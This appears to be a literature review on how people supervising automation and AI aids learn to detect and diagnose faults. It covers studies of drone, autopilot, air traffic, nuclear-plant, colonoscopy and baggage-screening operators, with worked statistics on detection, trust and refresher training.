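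### Watching a robot fail

In the Berlin experiments, students experienced the failures while they were responsible for the system, but people may also learn something from only watching a machine fail. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic water bottle in the bin. Before each video, participants bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

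The researchers combined each person's bet and confidence rating into one score, positive for the robot and negative for the coin. Someone who first bet on the robot with a confidence of 4, then on the coin with a confidence of 3, would go from +4 to −3, a change of −7.

Each participant first saw one of 11 videos. The robot failed in five of them, failed and then succeeded in another five, and succeeded without failing in one.

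| What the robot did | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Froze before picking up the bottle | −2.46 |
| Put a marker pen in a mug instead | −1.68 |
| Put a stapler in the bin instead | −0.67 |
| Put a reusable flask in the bin instead | +0.19 |
| Succeeded | +1.31 |

Physical failures seemed to lower participants' ratings of the robot more than handling the wrong object did. But after the researchers corrected for multiple tests, the evidence that the five failures differed did not meet their threshold. They had much stronger evidence that participants rated the robot lower after failure videos than after videos that ended in success. If the robot failed and then completed the task in the same video, participants rated it about as highly as if it had never failed.

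Learning by watching also has a limit, because observers can't learn to be careful from a failure they don't recognize. Of the people who saw the flask video, 42% thought the robot had succeeded, although the water bottle was still on the table. The Berlin researchers avoided this problem by telling students how many faults they had found.

#### How fast successes restored confidence

All participants next watched two videos in which the robot succeeded. After that, 95% bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3. People who had first seen an outright failure were still a little less confident, averaging 3.88 compared with 4.58 for everyone else. They had also seen one fewer success, so the gap may not be entirely due to the failure.

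Their confidence was high for so little evidence. Someone who began with no opinion about the robot, and treated every success rate as equally likely, would estimate the chance of another success after one failure and two successes as

(2 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 60%

That justifies only a slight preference for the robot over a coin flip. People who already expected robots to be reliable could reasonably have been more confident.

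Two successes restored most of the trust that the robot's viewers had lost, whereas the Berlin students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain theirs. The students lived through the failures and the viewers watched them, but the two experiments differed in almost everything else, including the machine, the length of the session and the way the researchers measured confidence. We therefore can't conclude that living through a failure damages trust more than watching one. The viewers also had something at stake, since those who had bet on a robot that failed lost two dollars.

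A bigger problem is that Violette and colleagues measured only what people believed about the robot. In Berlin, people kept checking even after their beliefs recovered, so a viewer's bets are weak evidence of how carefully that person would supervise the robot. Violette and colleagues gave viewers nothing to check and no way to stop the arm, and they acknowledge that being able to intervene might change the results.

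Nobody appears to have compared people who watched a machine fail with people who lived through the same failure. The Berlin experiments compare living through a failure with hearing that one could happen, and the robot experiment has only viewers. A yoked design like Funke's could make the missing comparison. One trainee would work with an aid that misses some faults and misdiagnoses others, a second would watch a recording of that session with the same feedback, and a third would get only a warning. All three would then supervise a new session alone. If the second trainee caught as many of the aid's errors as the first, instructors could show a recorded failure to a whole class instead of staging one for each person.

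## Should people who will only supervise first learn the job by hand?

People who may have to take over a machine's job need to practise it by hand. For people who will only supervise, there is little evidence that manual training helps, and in drone experiments at Duke University it may have made novices perform worse. Practice at diagnosing faults looks like a better use of their time. *Using problem-based exploratory training to improve pilot understanding of autopilot functions* (van Leeuwen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) reports a flight-simulator experiment in which pilots who had to work out autopilot failures with a few hints later diagnosed about three quarters of the failures they met, compared with about half for pilots who had heard the explanation first.

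### What manual training might fix

Supporters and critics of manual training could both cite an accident at a plant in Nanjing that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon for a steelworks. Operators there supervise a control algorithm that adjusts the plant when the steelworks needs more or less oxygen. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes how an engineer's calibration left an important sensor reading about 2.6% too low. The algorithm acted on the false readings and caused a nitrogen blockage. The operators did not recognize that its actions were abnormal and left it running until an alarm went off. They then took over by hand, but so slowly and inefficiently that the plant passed the point at which production has to stop. The accident lasted six hours.

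These operators failed at both detection and recovery. Manual practice is the obvious remedy for the poor recovery, but it is much less clear that practice would have helped them notice the algorithm's mistake, since they may have had a poor understanding of the algorithm even if they knew the plant well.

The case for manual training usually covers both detecting faults and recovering from them. Bainbridge argued that operators acquire the knowledge they need in emergencies by using it, and Kessel and Wickens found that steering a cursor helped people notice its faults when they later only watched. Accident investigators have also blamed a lack of practice. In 2009 the automatic flight system of Air France flight 447 detected faulty airspeed readings over the Atlantic and handed control to the crew, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. According to *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated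 Marine Navigation Systems*, the accident report's contributing causes included "the absence of any training, at high altitude, in manual aeroplane handling". Because the system had already detected the sensor fault, the accident mainly supports manual training for recovery.

One objection to teaching the job by hand is the cost. Duke University's *Experimental Overview*, a plan for a study of drone training, notes that US military drone pilots typically still start at a general flight school. There they learn to control an aircraft's basic movements, which drones increasingly handle by themselves. The researchers wanted to know whether a shorter course in supervision would work as well.

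Learning to fly by hand also doesn't teach a pilot how an autopilot works. Van Leeuwen and colleagues cite research on accidents between 2001 and 2007, in which inadequate knowledge of the automatic systems contributed to more than 40% of cases. They also cite a 2013 survey in which 61% of pilots reported several problems with the automation during their first six months on their current type of aircraft, and only 25% thought their preparation had been adequate, although nearly all of these pilots must have learned to fly by hand first.

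Manual habits may interfere with supervising. Someone who learned to fly a drone with joysticks may use them when it would be better to set a new route and let the drone follow it.

### Three groups of drone pilots

The Duke researchers built two tablet interfaces for a small drone. On the manual interface, people flew the drone with two joysticks. On the supervisory interface, they placed waypoints on a map and the drone flew from one to the next by itself. The researchers planned to recruit 36 people and give them three kinds of training, with higher pay for longer courses.

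| Training | Interface in the test mission | Pay |
|---|---|---|
| Manual only | Manual | $40 |
| Manual and supervisory | Supervisory | $50 |
| Supervisory only | Supervisory | $25 |

The second and third rows give the useful comparison for training, because both groups flew the mission with the same interface.

In the mission, an earthquake had damaged a nuclear reactor. Participants had to fly the drone through the building to a control panel, read the reactor's status and fly back. After they read the panel, the experimenters played the sound of an explosion and changed the building so that the drone could not leave the way it had come in. Participants had to work out what was different and plan another way out.

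The researchers expected supervisory control to work better than manual control under normal conditions. Among people using the supervisory interface, they expected extra manual training to make no difference at first but to help once something went wrong. The second prediction fairly represents the case for manual training, which is that it helps mainly in emergencies.

In a master's thesis on the experiment, *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy*, Kim (2018) reported that the supervisory-only group outperformed the manual-only group, as expected, but the group trained on both interfaces did surprisingly poorly. Kim concluded that additional training can degrade people's existing skills and teach them skills they don't need.

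In *The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, Kim, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues analysed how people controlled the drone from moment to moment. They used hidden Markov models, which infer a person's unseen strategy from a sequence of actions. For example, a run of new waypoints followed by small joystick movements might indicate that someone had switched from travelling to inspecting. In this analysis, people with both kinds of training were less able to choose the right action at the right time than people trained only to supervise. The supervisory interface also tended to produce more successful missions than the manual one, but that difference was not statistically significant. The thesis and the article seem to describe the same flights, so they count as one piece of evidence.

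#### Why might extra training have hurt?

One possible reason is that the supervisory interface had joysticks too. Duke University's *Interface Overview* describes an "inspection mode" with a live camera view and a joystick on either side. Operators had to keep deciding whether to set waypoints or steer, and those with more steering practice may have steered at the wrong moments. The joysticks also gave the supervisory-only group some manual control, so the experiment compared more manual practice with less.

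Poorer preparation for emergencies is unlikely to explain why the group with both kinds of training performed poorly. Duke University's *Training Overview* describes an emergency module that covered the limits of the automation and how to avoid obstacles. It appears to mark this module as not applicable to the supervisory-only group. If that group did skip it, the group with both kinds of training had a further advantage, which makes its performance even more surprising.

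The difference could also be due to chance. If the researchers divided 36 people evenly, each group had only 12. Suppose nine people in one group and five in another completed the mission. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in five even if the training made no difference.

The researchers scored how long people took to reach the panel and return, whether they read it correctly, and whether they crashed. These scores don't measure fault detection, because everyone heard the explosion and nobody had to detect the emergency. The building had changed, but the drone still worked normally. A person who is slow to plan a new route might still be quick to notice a drone drifting off course.

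### When the drone's software made mistakes

Another Duke experiment, reported in *The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements* (Cummings, Huang and colleagues, 2019), comes closer to fault detection. Operators looked for targets in a drone search task. At the lowest level of automation, they searched the images themselves. At the highest, an algorithm presented its best guess at a target, which was occasionally wrong. Only some operators received skill-based training, meaning practice in the low-level work that automation would otherwise take over.

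Skill-based training did not affect search times, but novices who received it and then worked with the algorithm misclassified more targets. Cummings and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of automation bias. More experienced operators misclassified significantly fewer targets when the algorithm was wrong.

So experience seemed to help where a short course did not. But the researchers could not assign people experience as they could assign them to a course, so experienced operators may have differed from novices in other ways, such as age, confidence or interest in the task. It is also unclear why training would make novices accept the algorithm's wrong guesses. Perhaps it made them more confident without making them much more accurate. A person can also misclassify a target by rejecting a correct guess, so the number of misclassifications alone doesn't show that the trained novices deferred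 to the algorithm.

The Duke results are too limited to establish that manual training harms supervisors, but they are a reason to doubt that a short manual course can do no harm, especially if it ends while people are still bad at the task.

### Are people who do the job well better at catching errors?

People who are good at a task by hand tend to be better at supervising a machine that does it. *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* (2024) tested this in simulated air traffic control. Participants first judged whether two aircraft were on course for a conflict by comparing when each would reach the point where their paths crossed. They then supervised automation that partly or fully detected and resolved such conflicts. When the automation failed, those with better manual skill intervened faster and more accurately, but manual skill left a substantial share of the differences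 between people unexplained.

This correlation could arise even if manual practice taught people nothing about supervision. People who judge speed and distance well, or who try harder, would do better at both tasks. A trainer could test this by giving the weaker half of the participants enough manual practice to match the stronger half. Their supervision should improve if manual skill itself caused the correlation, but stay about the same if effort or general ability did. As the paper's title suggests, the result is more useful for selecting supervisors than for training them.

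The same team later ran a similar experiment, reported in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025). In it, 204 students judged 560 pairs of aircraft, each shown for 3.5 seconds. Every student then received basic training and half an hour of manual practice at the controller's job, so this experiment couldn't show what manual practice adds either.

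The students then supervised automation for three half-hour sessions. It handled 24 of 30 conflicts correctly and missed the rest. For half the students, the automation resolved conflicts by itself, while for the other half it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to decide whether each pair would conflict. Students who still made this decision themselves were faster to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed.

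The two groups had the same manual training, so that difference concerns the operator's role when the fault occurred. It suggests that an employer who wants alert supervisors could leave them some of the work instead of sending them on a manual course, though the automation would then save less labour.

The aircraft-judging task, which takes only about an hour, could also be used for a proper training experiment. One group could judge the pairs, another could watch automation judge them, and both could then supervise the same imperfect system. The simulation already includes near-misses, pairs of aircraft that come close without conflicting, so the researchers could count false alarms as well as hits.

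### Working out what the autopilot can still do

Van Leeuwen and colleagues trained pilots to understand the machine they would supervise. The 45 participants were light-aircraft pilots qualified to fly on instruments. The researchers excluded anyone qualified on a specific aircraft type, because those pilots have much experience with automation. The simulated aircraft was a Piper Seneca, as in the Delft experiment on engine failure and ice.

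An autopilot has several modes, and each depends on particular sensors. Three of the modes that control the Seneca's vertical movement show how this works:

| Mode | What it does | Sensors it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch Hold | Keeps the nose at its current angle | Attitude |
| Altitude Hold | Keeps the current altitude | Attitude and static pressure |
| Flight Level Change | Climbs or descends at a chosen airspeed | Attitude, static pressure and dynamic pressure |

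If the tube that measures dynamic pressure becomes blocked, the airspeed reading rises as the aircraft climbs, even though the real speed may not have changed. Flight Level Change then acts on a false airspeed, while the other two modes still work. If the computer that processes all the pressure readings fails, only Pitch Hold still works. A pilot who understands these dependencies can use the symptoms to work out which part has failed and choose the most capable mode that doesn't need it.

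All the pilots had two hours of training, which included five failures. They faced each failure twice in a row and learned its cause and solution before the second attempt. Only the first attempt differed between the groups of 15.

| First attempt at each failure | Correct diagnoses in the later test |
|---|---|
| Explanation of the problem and solution beforehand | 48.6% |
| No explanation and no hints | 51.4% |
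| No explanation, but two hints | 74.3% |

The first hint came 30 to 60 seconds after the failure and narrowed the possible causes. One example was "Can we find out at which heading we are currently flying?" The second hint came near or after the end of the attempt and narrowed the possible solutions.

The pilots then flew six test flights, each with one failure. Four of the failures were new, and two had come up in training. Pilots who had explored with hints diagnosed significantly more of them than pilots who had explored alone (p = 0.004) or heard the explanation first (p = 0.001). Diagnosis was about as accurate for new failures as for practised ones. (The averages correspond to 78, 54 and 51 correct diagnoses out of 105, or seven per pilot, although the article describes only six test flights.)

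The researchers also timed how long pilots took to select the best modes that still worked. The two groups that had explored took 121 and 125 seconds on average, while the group that heard the explanation first took 152. Only one of the two differences was statistically significant at the corrected threshold, and the article is inconsistent about which one.

These results are informative about learning because all three groups had much the same experience of manual control and failures. Every pilot flew the same simulator and went through the same failures twice. The groups differed in whether pilots had to find the answer themselves, by comparing instruments and trying out modes. They did about equally well on a multiple-choice test of how the autopilot works, with medians of six or seven out of ten. The hints seem to have done more to help pilots use what they knew than to add to their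 knowledge.

The benefit of hints seems to conflict with the results from the simulated nuclear plant of Matarese and colleagues, where people without an adviser learned more than most of those who had one. The kind of help may explain the difference. The plant's adviser offered the next action and the reason for it, whereas the pilots got hints about where to look and had to draw the conclusion themselves. Many pilots who explored alone may have searched at random and never found the principle they were supposed to learn from the failure.

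But the test favoured the group with hints in one way. During training, those pilots had a moment after the hints to suggest a diagnosis before they heard the answer, while the pilots who heard the explanation first never needed to suggest one. The researchers later tested the pilots by asking for a diagnosis, so some of the gain may have come from practising that task.

The experiment also measured diagnosis more than detection. Some of the failures came with an indication on the display, and the pilots gave their diagnoses after landing or at the end of the scenario. Every test flight contained a failure, so there were no normal flights on which pilots could raise a false alarm. The pilots were tested on the same day they trained, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts.

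### Practising mistakes in a partly automated car

Roberts, Hanson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of a 3M (mistakes, mentoring, and mastery) training program*, studied a driver-training programme that used a similar mixture of mistakes and help. It was for cars with level 2 automation, which can steer and control their speed but need a driver to supervise them continuously. The researchers randomly assigned 36 drivers to the interactive programme, a user manual or a placebo course, then observed them in a driving simulator.

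Drivers from the interactive programme took back control more effectively when the automation reached its limits. They also had better situation awareness (knowledge of what was happening around them), and their trust in the automation improved. The improvement in trust is encouraging for trainers who worry that showing people a machine's weaknesses will put them off using it.

All the participants could presumably drive already, so the programme taught them when and how to take over from the automation, not how to drive by hand. The experiment supports interactive training over reading a manual, but it did not test the effects of the mistakes, the mentoring and the practice separately. A driver who watched a film of the same mistakes with the same commentary might have learned just as much.

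A system reaching its limits is also somewhat different from a fault. The automation may be working exactly as designed, and the driver has to know when that isn't enough. A study could test whether the training also helps with faults by having a camera gradually go out of alignment on an ordinary road.

### A controller that makes errors on purpose

After the Nanjing accident, Yang and colleagues developed a simulator course in which a control algorithm trains the plant's operators. The algorithm first demonstrates how to change the plant's oxygen output. Then it shares the controls with the trainee, gives advice on request, and takes over if the trainee struggles. Finally, it becomes a "troublemaker" and makes errors that the trainee has to catch. It may aim for the wrong targets, move the valves at mismatched rates, or use false sensor readings like those behind the accident.

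The troublemaker would be a good way to give operators experience with failures, but Yang and colleagues used it in their experiment only to test people after training.

One of two novices with similar initial skill trained with the algorithm in its first four roles, and the other trained with the plant's chief operator. Both took 27 examinations in changing the plant's output by hand. In the last six, the novice trained by the algorithm averaged 91.7 points out of 100, compared with 85.3 for the other.

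Both novices then supervised the algorithm through three tasks in which it made errors. The novice the algorithm had trained took over earlier and scored higher. The fastest takeover still came 114 seconds after the error began, because wrong decisions take time to visibly affect the plant.

Only one person was trained each way, so the difference could easily come from the people rather than the training. The novice who took over earlier was also better at running the plant by hand, so we can't tell how much of the result came from manual skill and how much from knowledge of the algorithm. But that novice had spent the course watching the same algorithm make good decisions and working alongside it, which could have taught the novice how it normally behaves. The operators in the Nanjing accident seem to have lacked this kind of knowledge.

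### What to practise for which job

The best evidence for each kind of practice concerns a different outcome, so a trainer has to identify what the supervisor will need to do before choosing between them.

| Practice | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Noticing a change in how a system responds, while watching it | Kessel and Wickens, with 18 students |
| Manual control added to supervisory training | Completing a drone mission that changes midway | No benefit and possible harm, according to Kim and Zhou and colleagues |
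| Failure experience with an automatic aid | Checking for the kind of failure already met | The Berlin experiments |
| Exploring failures with hints | Diagnosing autopilot failures on the same day | van Leeuwen and colleagues, with 45 pilots |
| Mistakes, mentoring and practice | Taking back control of a partly automated car | Roberts and colleagues, with 36 drivers |

Operators at the Nanjing plant have to run it by hand when the algorithm fails, so they need manual training even if it doesn't help them detect faults. Operators also lose manual skill that they don't use, so those who need it have to keep practicing. A supervisor who can only stop the machine and call for help has much less use for manual skill, and should probably spend most of their training learning how the machine normally behaves and working through its failures.

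Manual practice may still be worthwhile if the likely faults change how the system responds to control, as in the cursor experiment. But none of these studies compared an hour of manual practice with an hour of training on the machine's failures, so how to divide training time between them remains a matter of judgement.

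## How can operators stay able to detect rare faults after training?

None of the usual remedies has strong evidence behind it. In laboratory experiments, people noticed nearly twice as many faults after they had done an automated task by hand for ten minutes, but the benefit faded, and a later study did not find it. Airports add fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. This is a good way to measure how well screeners detect threats, but the evidence that it helps them find real ones is indirect. Refresher practice probably matters most for diagnosis and other mental skills, which seem to fade faster than skill at the controls.

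### Why rare faults go unreported

Faults are usually frequent in training. The students in the cursor experiment saw a fault about every 30 seconds, whereas an operator at work may see one in 1,000 episodes. Observer A from the earlier example reports 80% of faults and raises a false alarm in 10% of normal episodes. The table shows A's results over 10,000 episodes.

| | One fault in 10 | One in 1,000, same cut-off | One in 1,000, stricter cut-off |
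|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Faults caught | 800 | 8 | About 2 |
| False alarms | 900 | 999 | 10 |
| Reports that are right | 47% | 0.8% | 14% |

In the middle column, A tells faulty from normal episodes as well as ever, but more than 99% of A's reports are wrong, so colleagues would soon start ignoring them. If A responds by becoming more cautious, until only one normal episode in 1,000 causes a false alarm, A's d′ is still 2.1, but A catches only 17% of the faults.

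Some of this caution is reasonable. If a fraction *p* of episodes are faulty, a person who wants to keep the total cost of errors down should report a fault only when

likelihood ratio > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an impression is in a faulty episode than in a normal one. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an operator should report a fault only when the ratio exceeds a cut-off of 9 when one episode in ten is faulty, or 999 when one in 1,000 is. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off of 999 drops to about 10. So an operator screening bags for bombs should keep a low cut-off however rare bombs are, but months of normal bags encourage a higher one.

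In visual search experiments, people are also less likely to find a target when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. In baggage screening, they attribute the extra misses to screeners becoming less ready to report a threat. If they are right, teaching screeners more about what bombs look like will not fully solve the problem, because their expectations also have to change.

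### Drifting attention

Screeners also get worse during a shift. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study in which detection started to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The hit rate dropped by 2% at first, then declined faster as the shift went on. European Union rules let screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. However, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* reports that little is known about how their performance changes over time.

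Pilots' minds wander more when they have less to do. In an experiment published in 2014, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center and elsewhere had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator and asked them roughly every two minutes what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, 12% when they steered by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and 7% when they steered by hand without one.

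### What pilots kept after years of automation

That experiment mainly tested which flying skills pilots keep after long use of cockpit automation. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, nearly three quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. In the simulator, they flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (abandoned landings) with different parts of the automation switched off.

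They still flew well by hand. Only two of the 16 said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director off, but the group strayed from just one of 48 assigned courses when flying arrivals that way. They controlled speed less precisely, and in one set of missed approaches they were more than 10 knots off for 12 of 32 assigned speeds.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the computer. Almost all of them could still tune the older radio equipment, but seven misjudged where to abandon the landing and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one completed the whole sequence without a navigation error.

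The researchers also gave the pilots three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that normally warns of them.

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% |

The pilots were good at detecting these faults but less good at dealing with them. With the lagging altimeter, 12 of the 16 followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. With the false airspeed, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning. But a pilot in a five-hour test session is probably more alert than one on a night flight over the Pacific, so detection rates may be lower in normal flying.

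The experiment doesn't prove that automation eroded the pilots' skills, because the researchers had no earlier scores for them and no comparison group who had flown without automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing odd instrument readings. But a 1971 experiment found a similar split. Pilots who stopped flying for four months after training to proficiency kept their hand-eye skills, while their memory for procedures and other mental skills deteriorated significantly.

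Inattention may have contributed. The pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (r = 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (r = 0.76). The researchers suggest that pilots who keep following what the computer does also keep using their mental skills. However, the study had only 16 pilots, and it is equally possible that the less able ones were more easily distracted.

### Doctors who got used to AI

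A study of colonoscopy suggests that unaided detection can decline within months. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for marking suspicious growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with those from the three months after, on days when the system was switched off.

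| | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI, with it switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI, with it switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-percentage-point fall in unaided detection has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would tend to lower detection, but more of them were men, who have more adenomas.

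The main objection is that something other than the AI may have changed. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were busier and may have been seeing patients with different problems. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, which might have shown whether the doctors had become less thorough.

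The last row of the table adds to the doubt. In a randomised trial, the same AI system raised detection by a relative 20% or so. If the doctors had become worse only at working without it, they should have found adenomas in more patients with it than before it was introduced. Instead they found them in fewer. Either the doctors had also become less careful when using the AI, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

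There are two more reasons for caution. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as we would expect if those early rates were partly luck. Advanced adenomas matter most for preventing cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). The study justifies running a randomised experiment, but it is weak evidence of how much skill doctors lose.

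Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. If the decline is real, forgetting probably didn't cause it, because the doctors in the study had practised for 27.6 years on average and are unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń's co-author Yuichi Mori told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

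### Fake threats in real bags

If people miss threats because threats are rare, one remedy is to show threats more often. Airports do this with *threat image projection*, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The idea predates airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to Broadbent, who wrote in 1964 about similar proposals for radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

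The screener presses a button when a bag looks suspicious, and the system immediately reveals whether it had added a fake threat to the image. If it had, the screener inspects the bag again without the fake. Otherwise, colleagues search the bag. Airports typically add fakes to between 1% and 4% of bags. At 2.9%, the rate at one European airport, a likelihood ratio of about 33 is enough to justify a report if misses and false alarms are equally bad. The required ratio would be vastly higher if the only threats were real bombs. As long as screeners can't tell fakes from real threats, they have to use the same cut-off for both.

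In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed four years of data from that airport, covering 1.2 million fakes and 728 screeners. They compared screeners' scores on the fakes with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items in their bags. Screeners passed 79% of these tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the fakes had about 46% better odds of passing, enough to raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

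This shows that airports can use fakes to identify the screeners who are better at finding real items, but not whether the fakes improved anyone's detection, because all the screeners worked with them. An airport could test for an improvement by switching the system off in half its lanes and running the same covert tests in all of them.

#### Learning to spot the fakes

One risk is that people learn to recognize the test images. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, scores on these fake images rose over the four years until many screeners were close to the maximum. The airport replaced as few as 10% of the images a year, so we can't tell from the data whether the screeners got better at the job or just got used to the images.

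Some of the fake threat images also look unrealistic. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners judged about a third of one airport's images this way. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. If screeners can recognize a fake by its blurred edge, seeing fakes no longer keeps them ready to report a real bomb.

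Screeners may also come to think of every threat as a test. When the system reports no fake in a suspicious bag, they may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore recommend keeping covert tests, which remind screeners that real items do turn up. They also advise airports to replace the easiest fakes first.

The method takes time as well, since screeners have to inspect some images twice. Judging one person fairly also takes many fakes. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. If 2.9% of bags show a fake, a screener has to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100. That is feasible at an airport, but a power plant that staged one fake fault a week would need almost two years. The plant would also have to keep anyone from shutting down real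 equipment in response to a fake fault.

### Feedback on hits and misses

Fake threats may help partly by giving operators feedback on their misses. In ordinary work, operators find out about their false alarms but seldom about the threats they missed. If a screener lets a knife through and nobody uses it, the screener never hears about it.

One-sided feedback of this kind can make operators too reluctant to report faults. In the middle column of the first table, observer A would hear "nothing was wrong" 999 times and "well spotted" 8 times, and would hear nothing about the two missed faults. Observer A would naturally learn to report less often. Feedback also reduced reporting in some of Szalma's vigilance tasks, even though the experimenter knew the right answers.

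To give operators useful feedback on misses, someone has to know which faults they did not report. Test items make this easy because the tester already knows the answer. Otherwise, a second person has to recheck a sample of the episodes that the operator passed as normal, which takes a lot of work when faults are rare. If one episode in 1,000 has a fault and the operator catches 80% of faults, the checker would have to recheck about 5,000 passed episodes to find a single miss.

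It also matters whether feedback counts false alarms as well as hits. The airport's system recorded hits but could not separate false alarms from bags that screeners had rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their hit rate, which screeners can raise just by reporting more bags.

There is little evidence that feedback helps on its own. Screeners who work with fake threats see more threats and get more feedback at the same time, so their results can't show which of the two helps.

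### Taking the task back for ten minutes

A third remedy is to return an automated task to the operator occasionally. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulation (*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, 1996). In a similar simulation, people had caught far fewer engine malfunctions once a machine was checking for them. In this study, participants had to catch the malfunctions that the automatic system missed during three half-hour sessions.

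One group took over the engine checks for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then handed them back to the automation. In a second group, only the members who had been doing badly did this. The control group left the checks to the automation throughout. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) collects the research group's earlier papers, which give figures for what appears to be the same experiment, with 18 participants.

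In the first 40 minutes, all three groups detected only about 35% of the malfunctions that the automation missed. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two groups that did it averaged about 62%, while the control group stayed near 30%. Everyone was again only monitoring the engine checks by then, so their role when the fault occurred does not explain the difference. Experienced pilots showed a similar benefit.

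The improvement wore off over about the next half hour. In another experiment, the researchers gave people the task back twice, about half an hour apart, and detection stayed above its earlier level for the rest of the two hours.

The manual work may have taught people something about the engine display, or it may just have got them looking at it again. The effect faded quickly, which suggests the second. Parasuraman and colleagues had no group that took a ten-minute break or did some other task, so any change of activity might have worked just as well.

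A later attempt did not find the lasting benefit. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave students repeated five-minute periods of manual control, with about 20 minutes of automation between them. The students detected more malfunctions during manual control, but no more than usual once the automation resumed. The manual periods may have been too short, and with only nine people in each condition, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

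#### The cost of switching

Operators lose the automation's help each time they take a task back, and frequent switching can also hurt performance. In one experiment in Morrison's collection, people or the computer switched the automation of a steering task on and off. Performance was worse with more switches, although the analysis was preliminary.

Operators can also lose track of which tasks are automated. Montgomery (2001), in *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, had students manage simulated reservoirs while responsibility for monitoring a set of gauges switched between them and the computer. When the computer controlled these handovers, students more often tried to reset gauges that were already under automatic control. They made fewer of these errors when the computer signalled that a handover was due and left them to carry it out.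 On a flight deck, it would be worse for a pilot to make the opposite mistake and leave a task undone because they thought it was automated.

A planned handover at a quiet time avoids most of this. It also fits the evidence better than an automatic handover, since participants who switched at a fixed time improved about as much as those who switched only if they were doing badly.

### Refresher practice

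Operators can also retrain before their skills fade, and how often they need to depends on the skill. US aviation rules partly reflect this. A pilot can fly alone in good weather after almost two years without flying, but can fly on instruments, which is mentally harder, only after a gap of six months or less.

The 747 experiment suggests that airline pilots spend more refresher time on navigation and diagnosis. The researchers thought some extra hand flying would also be worthwhile, and warned that their results apply only to pilots who had already learned to fly by hand thoroughly. A new generation of pilots who trained mostly with the automation on might lose their manual skill much sooner.

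But refresher training doesn't necessarily help. Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but these seven did no better than the others on any of the three faults. The groups were tiny, so this is weak evidence. A likely explanation is that the airlines rehearse the same few failures every time, and the Berlin experiments suggest that experience with one kind of failure does little to help with another.

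Varying the material should help. Schwaninger and Wales describe software for training baggage screeners, which gets harder as each person improves, and they report better detection a year later. Screeners also gain experience on the job during that year, so measuring how much of the improvement comes from the software would require a comparison group.

The main expense of refreshers is time away from work and, for jobs like flying, simulators. Computer-based exercises are cheaper and may be enough for practicing diagnosis, which needs realistic readings more than realistic controls. Refreshers can also leave operators overconfident, because in a simulator they know a fault is coming. Instructors could include sessions without faults and count the false alarms.

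## Do people find an AI agent's faults better by watching it or by questioning it?

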